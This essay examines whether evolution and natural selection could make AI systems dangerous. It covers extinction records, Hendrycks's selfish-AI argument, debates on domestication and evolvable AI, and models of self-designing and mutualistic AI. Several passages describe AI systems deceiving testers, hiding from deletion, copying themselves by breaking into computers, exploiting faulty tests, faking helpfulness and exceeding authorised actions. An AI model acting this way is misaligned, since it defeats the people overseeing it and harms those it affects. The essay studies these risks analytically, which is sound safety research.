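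Freitas-Groff counts only living species as newcomers, which leaves out the extinct hominins that may have helped eliminate East Africa's large carnivores. Including them would add both newcomers and extinctions, so it isn't obvious whether the average would rise or fall.

Freitas-Groff also takes the share of species that died out after one newcomer arrived, 50%, and uses it as the probability that AI will eliminate one particular species. The two are equal only if humans are as vulnerable as a large mammal picked at random. Humans do breed slowly, but there are eight billion of them, spread across every continent, and they could work out why if their numbers began to fall.

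The share of mammal genera lost depends on which mammals are counted. Hatfield and colleagues estimate that the world has lost 43% of its large-mammal genera over the past 130,000 years, but only 11% of all mammal genera. Because these losses followed the spread of a single species, the more than 100 extinctions are not separate tests of what intelligent newcomers do.

The estimate for resources has a similar problem. An average share of 6% might mean that AI would almost certainly take 6% of the world's resources, which people could live with, or that it had a 6% chance of taking all of them, which people might not survive.

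Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and presents the numbers as a starting point. It still shows which assumptions lead to a high or low estimate. Someone who treats humans as the only relevant newcomer should start much more worried than someone who averages over all primates.

### What the record supports without a number

Purens draws on the same history in the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, but doesn't calculate a probability. Purens argues that intelligent newcomers can cause extinctions quickly and that direct competition seems to raise the risk. The post also gives two hopeful examples: African animals that evolved alongside humans, and dogs, which formed a partnership with humans.

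The extinctions show that a newcomer can eliminate many species without wanting to. By the end of the main wave, there were only about five million people, and they didn't need to know that a species was dying out to cause its extinction. AI systems wouldn't have to be hostile to people to endanger them.

But most of the large mammals that died out were probably prey, so direct competition poorly describes their extinction. Freitas-Groff replies to this kind of objection that hunting is just one way of using an ecosystem without regard for other species. How a species uses an ecosystem still matters, though. In the island bird data he cites, each introduced mammal that preys on birds raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

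AI systems don't eat people, so extinction rates from hunting may be too high to use as a guide. A closer parallel is land clearing, in which people destroy an animal's habitat to use the land for something else. The danger to people would then depend on how much land, energy and water AI systems took, and whether people could stop them.

The hopeful examples give only limited reason for hope, too. African animals had a very long time to adapt to human hunters, and some species still died out. People can change their laws and habits much faster than elephants can evolve, but AI systems are also changing much faster than early hunters did. Dogs gained food and protection, but people decide which of them breed.

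Another problem with using extinction as the measure is that the second species argument predicts a loss of control. Gorillas, wolves and cattle have all survived, but people strongly influence how many of each there are. Wolves, for example, are returning to Europe because people allow it, and people could stop allowing it. The record therefore supports the worry about losing control better than the worry about extinction.

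## Will selection give AI systems the traits of a dominant species?

People took land and prey from other species because they needed food and shelter, and natural selection had given them strong drives to get both. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI systems would have no such drives, because the human desire to dominate came from evolution and machines did not evolve. If Zador and LeCun are right, an AI system could be far more intelligent than people and still have no interest in controlling them.

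### Displacing others without a drive to dominate

One reply is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. An AI system whose goal was to cure a disease could do more with ten data centres than with one, and it couldn't finish if somebody switched it off. It might therefore try to gain resources and keep running even if it had no instinct to do either. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence.

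The idea applies only to a system that plans ahead and can act outside its immediate task. The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it weak in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, noting that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program considers only moves on the board, so it has no way to resist being switched off. Agents that write software and use the internet have many more options. The OpenAI agents that coordinated attacks on outside systems in 2026 went well beyond what anyone had authorised, whether or not they had anything like a drive to dominate.

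Another reply is that a species can displace others without wanting anything. For example, the invasive plant *Senecio inaequidens* took over experimental plots where it had a head start. Even manipulation doesn't require intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

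Plants and viruses affect other species but don't control them, so these examples support the worry that AI systems could crowd people out more than the worry that they could rule them. They also raise a problem for Zador and LeCun's objection, because the plant and the virus got their abilities from natural selection. If selection also acts on AI systems, the fact that the first ones didn't evolve no longer supports the objection much.

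### Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970. None of them requires genes or living things, so software can meet them.

| Condition | What it requires | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals have different traits | Met: models have different weights, and instances of one model can have different instructions, tools and memories |
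| Differential fitness | Some variants survive and reproduce more than others | Met: companies run many copies of some models and retire others |
| Heredity | Offspring resemble their parents | Partly met: a new model may start from an older one's weights or learn from its output, but developers can also start afresh |

All three conditions have to hold for the same trait. If one agent finds a way to get more computing time, that is variation, and it may give the agent an advantage. But if its memory disappears when the task ends, no later agent inherits the method, and selection can't build on it.

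In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most typical cases, small random changes arise in each generation, and offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents. In AI development, by contrast, computers copy weights almost perfectly, so copying errors supply little variation, and engineers make large changes on purpose. Developers also borrow methods from one another, so a system can inherit traits from several earlier ones.

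*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports Darwinian evolution in language models that reproduced with heritable variation and, under selection, became better at replicating. The models depended on their surroundings to run, train and sample them, as a virus depends on its host's cells. Their evolution may also limit itself, because a lineage that copies itself perfectly produces no new variation for selection to act on.

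### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

The best-known argument that selection will make AI systems dangerous comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

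Hendrycks supports the first premise by pointing to competition between companies and between countries. In his account, an AI agent that works well for a year gets less supervision, because checking its work costs money. Companies then give agents vaguer tasks and more authority, and companies that refuse lose business to competitors. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people have little influence over what the next generation is like. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could pass within minutes. The most capable models currently take months to train, but agents can rewrite their own instructions much faster.

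For the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only tries to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that helps it. Suppose that 1% of agents are of the second kind and that this advantage lets them multiply 5% faster each generation. After 100 generations, they would make up about 57% of the population. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful developers' agents would outcompete its own.

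Evolution can also produce cooperation, as it did in ants, but Hendrycks doubts that this would help people. One reason is Hamilton's rule, under which evolution favors helping relatives, because an AI system and a person have zero relatedness. Cooperation could still benefit both sides if each needed something from the other, but Hendrycks expects people to have less and less to offer.

### Breeding for docility

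Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that the two premises use "natural selection" in different senses. In the first, it covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including a company choosing which model to release. In the second, it has to mean blind selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever reproduces most becomes common. Animals that evolve this way are usually selfish. But when people choose which individuals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want.

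Domestication can greatly change a species' behavior because people choose which animals breed. They have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. If rejection by customers and regulators made careless AI agents multiply 5% more slowly in each generation, the agents' share in the earlier example would fall from 1% to less than 0.01%.

Boudry and Friederich warn, however, that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some breeders deliberately bred fighting dogs, and an army could likewise select the AI systems that are best at killing. Domesticated animals can also become feral when humans stop controlling their reproduction, and blind selection then resumes. Australia's dingoes, for example, descend from domestic dogs but hunt and breed for themselves.

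A dog breeder can usually see whether a dog is aggressive, but an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but the selfishness could have another source that their argument doesn't cover, such as a flaw in training or the fact that resources are useful for many goals.

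When crop breeders selected for one trait, they often didn't know which others they were changing. For thousands of years they chose plants by taste or yield without understanding genetics, and new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous. AI developers have a similar problem because they can test how a model behaves but understand only part of how it works.

If developers remove only the AI systems whose faults they can see, they may favour systems whose faults are hidden. Hand weeding has had a similar effect in rice fields. Farmers pull out the barnyard grass they recognise, so the plants that look most like rice survive. Over many generations, this produced a form of barnyard grass that is hard to tell from rice when young. Farmers did not want this result, and it required no intent to deceive.

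### When customers choose badly

Companies select AI systems for profit, so the effect on people depends largely on whether profitable traits are also good for them. Boudry and Friederich give aviation as a hopeful example. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators punish unsafe airlines. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing.

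Passengers want to arrive alive, and crashes are obvious, but people may like a chatbot trait that harms them. If a company measures success by how long people keep talking, a version that flatters them may do better than one that just answers their questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, which had favoured the flattery.

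Boudry compares AI systems that are bred to be engaging with cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from the companies' aims and doesn't require the product to be selfish. That seems right about motive, but people's attachment to a model can also make it harder to remove. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. A model can therefore gain some of the staying power of a successful species without trying to survive, because people choose what they enjoy.

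### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, *PNAS* published *Evolvable AI* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, describes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The first closely resembles domestication, and the second closely resembles domesticated animals going feral.

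The best evidence about ecosystem scenarios comes from simulations such as Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. Tierra's organisms were short programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Random changes soon produced parasites about half as long, which had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Programs that exploited the parasites evolved later. None of these programs was intelligent, and Ray hadn't designed any of them to exploit others.

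Müller and colleagues expect AI systems to evolve faster than animals, partly because AI systems could inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms their parent developed at work. But if an AI agent learns a better way to write software, its copies can have that skill from the start. AI systems could also design improvements instead of waiting for them to arise by chance.

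AI systems can also exchange parts between lineages. Developers can merge the weights of two models, or add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives a model a new skill. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support Müller and colleagues' proposal to treat such parts as genetic material. Bacteria exchange genes similarly. Boudry and Friederich think such exchange makes evolution less Darwinian, since it blurs the lineages that are supposed to compete. But bacteria have spread antibiotic resistance this way, so a harmful trait can spread even when lineages are blurred, because selection can act on the exchanged part itself.

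Müller and colleagues also see an important difference between breeding cattle for milk or meat, which didn't help the animals escape, and selecting AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around their controls. According to the HUN-REN summary, any imperfect control on reproduction will favour whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

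Suppose that 1,000 stray copies of an AI agent are spreading online, and that 10 of them have a heritable change that makes them hard to detect. Each time people search for the copies, they delete 95% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the hidden ones. After two searches, about nine copies are left, and six of them are hidden. If the survivors multiply, most of the new population will be hard to detect. This could not happen if all the copies were identical, because none would be more likely than the others to survive a search.

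### Where the two sides agree

Boudry answered in a letter that *PNAS* published in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, quote him as calling their view of "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated. Their exchange and Boudry's longer essays show that they agree on several points:

- Natural selection can act on software as well as on living things.
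- Breeding by people and selection in an open environment can favour very different traits.
- AI systems that evolved without human control would be dangerous and hard to eliminate, even if they were less intelligent than people.
- The copying that AI systems have done so far is not a result of such evolution.
- Governments should ban the release of AI agents that replicate themselves.

Boudry even thinks somebody will probably release such agents eventually, by accident or on purpose. The remaining disagreements are about how soon this could happen and how much damage it would do.

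| Question | Boudry | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How close is uncontrolled evolution? | Current methods aren't bringing it near | Close enough to need regulation now |
| Does breeding for ability weaken control? | Not by itself | Yes, because ability helps with deception and escape |
| Is it enough to test behaviour? | Animal breeders managed without understanding genetics | No, because tests can miss rare catastrophic failures |
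| What would feral AI systems do? | Compete with defenders for a long time, like computer viruses | Possibly replace or dominate humans |

How close AI systems are to selection outside human control depends largely on what counts as control. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a language model rewrites a programming agent and keeps new versions that do well on tests. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, so this is still breeding. Müller and colleagues also note that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so many people with different aims are selecting at the same time. Boudry compares them to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan. That comparison holds while people decide which copies run, but would fail if a modified agent started copying itself.

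*Reply to Boudry* cites two experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without being explicitly told to and in the other by breaking into computers. Evolution would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways and to keep reproducing for many generations. The experiments show that self-copying, one part of an ecosystem scenario, is possible, and they weaken the comparison with docile cattle.

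Müller and colleagues have the better argument about tests. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no catastrophic failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Dog breeders faced the same uncertainty, but a single vicious dog can do only limited harm.

Boudry's case that feral AI systems wouldn't be catastrophic is also open to doubt. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. This is mostly true of species that have lived together for a long time, but rats helped to wipe out many island birds that had never encountered them before. Boudry accepts that early humans were an exception, and adds that people, unlike mammoths, would have other AI systems to help defend them. Whether that would be enough depends on which side improves faster and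 how reliable the defending systems are.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model's apparent deception serves no interest of the model's own, because its future reproduction doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is doubtful when developers choose which version of a model to keep partly based on its answers. A version that hides its mistakes may then be copied more than one that admits them, even if it wants nothing.

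Rana and Singh suggest making the dispute easier to settle by checking five things about each AI system: whether it can start new instances by itself, whether changes persist in later instances, what produces those changes, what makes some variants more successful, and how much access the system has to the outside world. Many agents can already start new instances by themselves and have access to the outside world. Whether changes persist probably deserves the most attention, because selection can't accumulate changes that don't last.

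### AI systems that design their successors

Breeding and blind selection aren't the only possibilities. AI systems could design their own successors while people decide which ones to run. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case. The number of copies of program n in the next generation is:

y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Here y_m(t) is the number of copies of program m in generation t, and f_m is its fitness, the amount of computing power people give to its descendants. Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor. The formula sums the contributions of all programs that might design n.

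In standard models of biological evolution, Q describes mutations, which are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris replaces these mutations with a branching tree of designs, in which each program can produce very different successors and no lineage returns to an earlier design. People control f but not Q, since they can refuse to run a successor but don't decide which successors an AI system will propose.

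Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, the whole population gets worse, and people have nothing better to choose. A program's long-term success also depends more on its descendants' fitness than on its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1.1, while program B and all its descendants have 2. After ten generations, one copy of A has led to about 7 programs and one copy of B to 1,024.

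Harris's main result also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Locked copies keep good designs from disappearing when their successors turn out worse. The fittest locked copies multiply fastest, and the population's average fitness approaches the highest level any design can reach.

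That is good news only if fitness measures what people want. Harris considers the case where people judge AI systems partly by impressions, so that fitness is the sum of real capability and successful deception. If capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 3, fitness reaches its maximum of 13 only when both are as high as possible. Selection therefore favours deception even though capability matters more. This happens even if the programs have no drive to dominate, and people control the programs' reproduction throughout.

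The result assumes that deception always adds to fitness and doesn't make a program worse at designing capable successors. Punishment could make deception reduce fitness instead. Suppose deception adds 3 points of fitness when it works and subtracts 20 when people discover it. It then raises fitness on average only if people catch it less than about 13% of the time. But punishment also favours the kinds of deception that people are worst at catching, just as weeding rice fields favoured grass that looked like rice.

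Harris suggests judging AI systems by objective tasks instead of human impressions. This would remove the reward for fooling a human judge, but it wouldn't stop systems from exploiting flaws in the tasks, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did with a faulty test. The model also leaves out AI systems communicating with each other, merging their code, or trying to adapt their designs to what people are doing. These omissions matter because they include the exchange of parts that worries Müller and colleagues.

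AI systems already do part of the work that Q represents. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Research includes many experiments that never affect a new model, so this figure doesn't measure how much of its successor Claude designed. People supervised the work and still decide which models the company trains and releases.

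Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which suggests one way the division of labour in Harris's model could break down. People can't check every experiment and answer, so they increasingly rely on AI systems to judge other AI systems. If those judgements determined which successors get computing power, AI systems would influence f as well as Q. People would still be the breeders in name, but they would choose from designs they didn't make, using assessments they couldn't easily check.

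## Does AI's dependence on humans protect them?

Even AI systems that design their own successors would stop running if people stopped supplying electricity and spare parts. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as much as people depend on "the lower animals". But people depend heavily on chickens and cattle and still kill billions of them every year, so dependence does not guarantee kind treatment.

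### What people supply

The table lists what AI systems get from people, with a rough judgement of how soon the systems would stop running if people completely withdrew each item.

| What AI systems need | What people do | How soon its loss would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power plants and grids | Minutes to days, once batteries and generators run out |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and water supplies | Minutes after a complete failure |
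| Repair | Replace broken chips, cables and power supplies | Months to years |
| New chips | Design, make and ship them | Years |
| Money | Pay for AI services and invest in data centres | Months, as owners ran out of cash |
| Legal permission | Let companies build and operate | At once, if a government enforced a shutdown |

The chips themselves might last for years. In 2024, Meta reported on a 54-day training run that used 16,384 chips, in which faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions. Even if every fault had permanently disabled a chip, the loss would be about 9% a year, and half the chips would still work after seven years. Software handled nearly all the interruptions in that run, and staff had to do significant work only three times.

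Without people, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks, long before their chips wore out. A gas plant needs a steady supply of fuel, and a nuclear reactor typically needs new fuel every 18 to 24 months. Solar panels can work for years with little attention, but a data centre that relied on them would also need batteries for the night.

Robots can replace some of this labour. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. The Japanese company Fanuc has long had factories where robots build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. These robots mostly repeat the same movements in places people have set up for them. Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible. In 2025, the company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW plant, though this was still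 a single job.

Making chips without people would be much harder. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, and each contains about 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. AI systems would have to automate much of that chain or manage with simpler chips.

An AI system doesn't need robots for physical work if it can pay people to do it. A company depends on its workers but can usually replace any one of them who refuses an order. AI systems with money could likewise get the labour they need without the consent of people in general. Their dependence on humans protects people only if people can withhold what AI systems need, which usually means acting together.

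### Voters and the carrying capacity

In November 2026, many Americans acted together to withhold support for data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that voters sided against them in every local ballot measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a Meta data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

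The measures varied in strength. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes the successful ones as bans or halts to all planned construction. That seems too sweeping, because *American Voters Overwhelmingly Reject AI Data Centers* (Gault, 2026) counts only six bans and 12 limits on how much power a data centre can draw. Others changed zoning rules or challenged decisions to rezone land, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

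In ecological terms, these voters were limiting the carrying capacity, K, for AI instances. Most of the measures restrict new construction, so they slow the growth of K without lowering it. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. If companies planned to expand from 100 units of capacity to 200, and restrictions blocked 45 of the new units, they would still have 155. Engineers could fit the planned number of instances into that capacity by cutting the computing power each one needs by about 23%, and companies could also build in other states or countries.

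Voters acted mainly because of electricity bills, water use and pollution, according to Mahoney. People can therefore limit AI's resources without agreeing that AI is dangerous. The voters won even though political groups linked to the AI industry spent millions on the elections, and Ruddock reports that this spending achieved little. But a town can refuse a data centre much more easily than a country can switch off the ones its hospitals and banks already use.

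### Partners that can punish

Soybeans and many related plants have bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plants can use. In return, the plants feed the bacteria sugar. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism. This one looks fragile because supplying nitrogen uses up some of the bacteria's energy, so a strain that took the sugar without supplying nitrogen should spread.

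Soybeans have a defence against root bacteria that stop supplying them with nitrogen. In 2003, the biologist Toby Kiers and her team surrounded some of the roots with air that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria there couldn't supply the plant. These bacteria produced only about half as many offspring as the others, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen supply. This defence can work without the plant understanding what the bacteria are doing, as long as the bacteria lose more from the plant's response than they gain by withholding nitrogen.

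This defence can weaken when the plant no longer needs its partner. Researchers in Michigan fertilised plots with nitrogen for 22 years, giving the plants a source besides the bacteria. Dylan Weese and colleagues reported in 2015 that clover grown with bacteria from those plots weighed 17–30% less than clover grown with bacteria from unfertilised ones. The fertilised plants had probably stopped favouring the better strains.

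A mutualism can also turn parasitic when one species evolves to get the benefits without helping its partner. Most yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and their caterpillars eat some of the seeds. A few species descend from these pollinators but now lay their eggs in fruit that grew from flowers other moths pollinated. They need the yucca as much as their ancestors did, but they no longer pollinate it.

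Parasites show most clearly that a species can depend on another and still harm it. Malaria parasites can't complete their life cycle without a host, yet those that infect humans kill around 600,000 people a year. A parasite only needs its host to live long enough for its offspring to reach another host.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses parasites that came from their hosts' own bodies. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish can spread from one animal to another, and the tumour cells have outlived the animals they came from by many generations. The devils' cancer usually kills them. Because people made AI systems, these cancers are a closer parallel to AI than malaria is, and the parallel suggests that AI's human origin doesn't protect people either.

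### How helping people could pay

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when selection would favour AI lineages that help people. The AI systems in the model don't care about people or plan ahead. In each generation, which is one cycle of training and release, an AI instance either helps people ("aligned") or spends all its resources on making more copies ("self-directed"). Helping uses a fraction c of the resources that would otherwise have gone to new copies.

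Helping people can benefit AI systems because a shared flaw, a power shortage or a shutdown can stop every instance of a lineage at once, and people then choose which ones to restore. If they prefer the ones that helped, helping is a small disadvantage in normal times but improves the chance of being restored after a disaster.

If people give no rewards in normal times, a lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is:

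p × log(h_A + h_H × [fs + (1 − f)(1 − s)]) + (1 − p) × log(m × (1 − fc))

- f is the share of the lineage's instances that help people.
- p is the probability of a shared failure in any generation.
- s is people's accuracy: they restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- h_H is how many instances carry on after a failure for each one that people restore.
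- h_A is how many carry on for each instance without human help, which measures self-repair.
- m is how many instances a self-directed one leads to in a normal generation.

The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so a single disaster can wipe out the gains of many good generations. Suppose that helping people reduces an instance's reproduction by 10%, people restore only helpful instances after a failure, and AI systems can't repair themselves. After 20 generations with one failure, a lineage in which half the instances help is about 40% larger than one in which they all do, and more than twice as large as one in which a tenth do. A lineage in which none help dies out at the failure because people restore none of its instances.

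Helping people gives an AI lineage an advantage only through what people give specifically to helpful instances. If AI systems make people richer and people then build more data centres for every lineage, the lineages that didn't help gain just as much without the effort of helping.

### Two limits on the protection

The share of helpful instances that gives the fastest growth is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p) × [(1 − s) + h_A/h_H] / (2s − 1)

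The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the restoration an instance can get without helping, either because people mistakenly restore instances that didn't help or because the lineage repairs itself. Selection favours no help if the result is negative, and help from every instance if it is above 1.

For any help to survive, people's accuracy must exceed a minimum:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

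Self-repair, relative to what people can restore, must also stay below a maximum:

h_A/h_H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

The table shows what these formulas imply when helping costs 10%.

| Chance of failure per generation | People's accuracy | Self-repair relative to human repair | Share of instances that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | None | 38% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
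| 5% | 90% | 40% | None |
| 5% | 70% | None | None |
| 2% | 90% | None | 8% |

With a 5% chance of failure per generation and no self-repair, the minimum accuracy is about 74%. At 90% accuracy, the maximum self-repair is about 32% of what people can do, so AI systems could stop helping long before they could fully replace human repair. With a 2% chance of failure, the minimum accuracy rises to about 86% and the maximum self-repair falls to about 6%. Making AI systems more reliable would therefore weaken this reason for them to help.

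Rewards in normal times work better. If people also give the instances they favour extra resources, worth a fraction B of an instance's normal output, selection favours help from every instance whenever (2s − 1) × B is at least c. When accuracy (s) is 90% and helping uses 10% of normal output (c), a reward of 12.5% is enough, however rare failures are.

### How the protection erodes

Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which this arrangement can break down.

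**AI lineages put resources into repairing themselves.** Helping people and building self-repair both use resources now to survive a failure later, so selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. When self-repair becomes the better option, the share of helpful AIs drops straight to zero rather than declining gradually. Improvements in robotics could therefore have little visible effect on AI behaviour until they made self-repair the better option.

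**The AI population outgrows human help.** People can restore only a limited number of instances after a failure. If the number of instances doubles, each gets half as much help on average, so self-repair becomes twice as important relative to human help, even if it hasn't improved. If self-repair starts at 1% of human repair, with 90% accuracy and a 5% chance of failure, help would disappear once the AI population had grown about 32-fold. The loss is permanent only if AI systems can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures keep reducing their numbers, and help can become worthwhile again.

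Finding out which AI systems really help takes effort, but everyone benefits when somebody does it. In the model, people who don't check therefore do better than people who do, and checking dies out. Checking can survive if the people who do it gain something extra for themselves, but only if enough people already check. If people who check are right 90% of the time and the rest choose at random, about 61% of people would have to check before selection favoured AI systems that help at all. This figure assumes a 5% chance of failure and no self-repair.

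Punishment can also backfire. Lo and Zhao consider people who reduce the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed, but who misjudge one system in ten. If really helping reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, faking help by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, a penalty between about 12% and 56% favours real help. A weaker penalty is too small to be worth avoiding, while a stronger one harms misjudged helpful systems so much that faking becomes the better strategy. The soybean doesn't face quite the same problem, because bacteria can't easily fake a supply of nitrogen.

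### When some help is not enough

Even if selection favours some help, the amount that is best for an AI lineage may be too little for people to survive. In the model, helpful instances raise human population growth and self-directed ones lower it, and both effects increase as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, the share of instances that must help is:

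harm per self-directed instance / (benefit per helpful instance + harm per self-directed instance)

If one self-directed instance does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least a third of instances must help to offset the harm. If the harm and the benefit are equal, at least half must. The 38% in the table would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

The two populations can also drive each other up or down. Fewer people can restore fewer AI instances, so AI lineages gain less from helping, which harms people further. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, the helpful share of AI rose high enough within ten human generations for lasting human population growth. Frequent early failures favoured people by slowing the growth of AI while human numbers were still rising.

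In this model, an AI population that can't repair itself at all never drives humanity to extinction. As people become scarcer, each failure destroys more of the AI population, and the harm to people eases. But this dependence doesn't prevent a severe decline in the human population first.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of plausible values, assuming no self-repair. Enough instances helped in only 2.4% of them. Adding rewards during normal times worth 20% of an instance's output raised this to 36.4%. These results suggest that restoring AI systems after failures is a weak incentive by itself, and that rewards during normal times matter more. The percentages aren't probabilities of survival, because nobody knows how likely the different values are.

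### How far to trust the model

The model treats helping people as a disadvantage to an AI lineage, but at present a lineage gets its computing power mostly by helping people. Lo and Zhao can represent this with large rewards in normal times, but most of their results set those rewards to zero. People also supply electricity and chips all the time, not only after a disaster. The bleaker results therefore fit 2026 less well than a possible future in which AI systems get and use resources largely without people.

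Another assumption also makes the model too optimistic. It has each instance of a lineage decide independently whether to help, so the lineage can hedge by having some instances help and others not. Instances that share weights may well all decide the same way. Lo and Zhao work out this case in an appendix, where either every instance helps or none does. With a 5% chance of failure and a 10% cost, the minimum accuracy rises from 74% to about 88%. At 90% accuracy, the maximum self-repair falls from 32% to about 2.5%.

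Another problem is that most of the results assume AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment after people gave up control, it typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, which is at least three centuries if a generation lasts six months. Companies will have redesigned AI systems many times by then. Developers' training choices are likely to matter much more than this slow selection, though a developer could build in self-repair within a few years because customers want reliable systems.

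The model's treatment of people is its least realistic part. People in the model inherit a habit of checking or not checking AI systems, and a habit spreads when the people who have it have more children. Real societies use taxes and laws to provide shared benefits. The votes on data centres show that many people can impose a limit with little burden on each of them. But those voters didn't have to judge whether an AI system was truly helpful, which is much harder than judging an electricity bill.

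Companies, not people in general, also mostly decide which AI systems to restore, so people's accuracy, s, depends on how closely profit tracks benefit. Nobody can estimate p from experience, because no failure has yet destroyed all of an AI lineage except the copies that people chose to restore. A developer with backups could restart every instance from a single file.

### Could humans and AI become one unit?

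Rewards and punishments matter only while the two sides remain separate. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in *PNAS* in 2025 that people and AI systems might instead merge into one "evolutionary individual", a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Such a merger happened well over a billion years ago, when one microbe came to live inside another and together they became the kind of cell that makes up all animals and plants.

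*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) presents three trends as early signs that people and AI are merging into a single unit: AI systems already influence whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI systems shape each other's behaviour, and many people find it increasingly hard to manage without AI. In a merged unit, people might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information. Hochberg says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy.

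Natural selection can act on a person and an AI as a pair only if the pair has something like offspring. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested copying the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to a device for their child when the child is born. Families whose combination of people and AI worked well would then pass that combination on. Rainey (2026) distinguishes three routes by which people and AI might grow together.

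| Route | What happens | Do people and AI reproduce as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | AI systems that don't reproduce change which people do well | No, only the people reproduce |
| Replicating AI lineages | Separate AI lineages form lasting partnerships with people | They could, if something keeps their interests aligned |
| Inherited AI | Children receive AI systems derived from their parents' | Yes |

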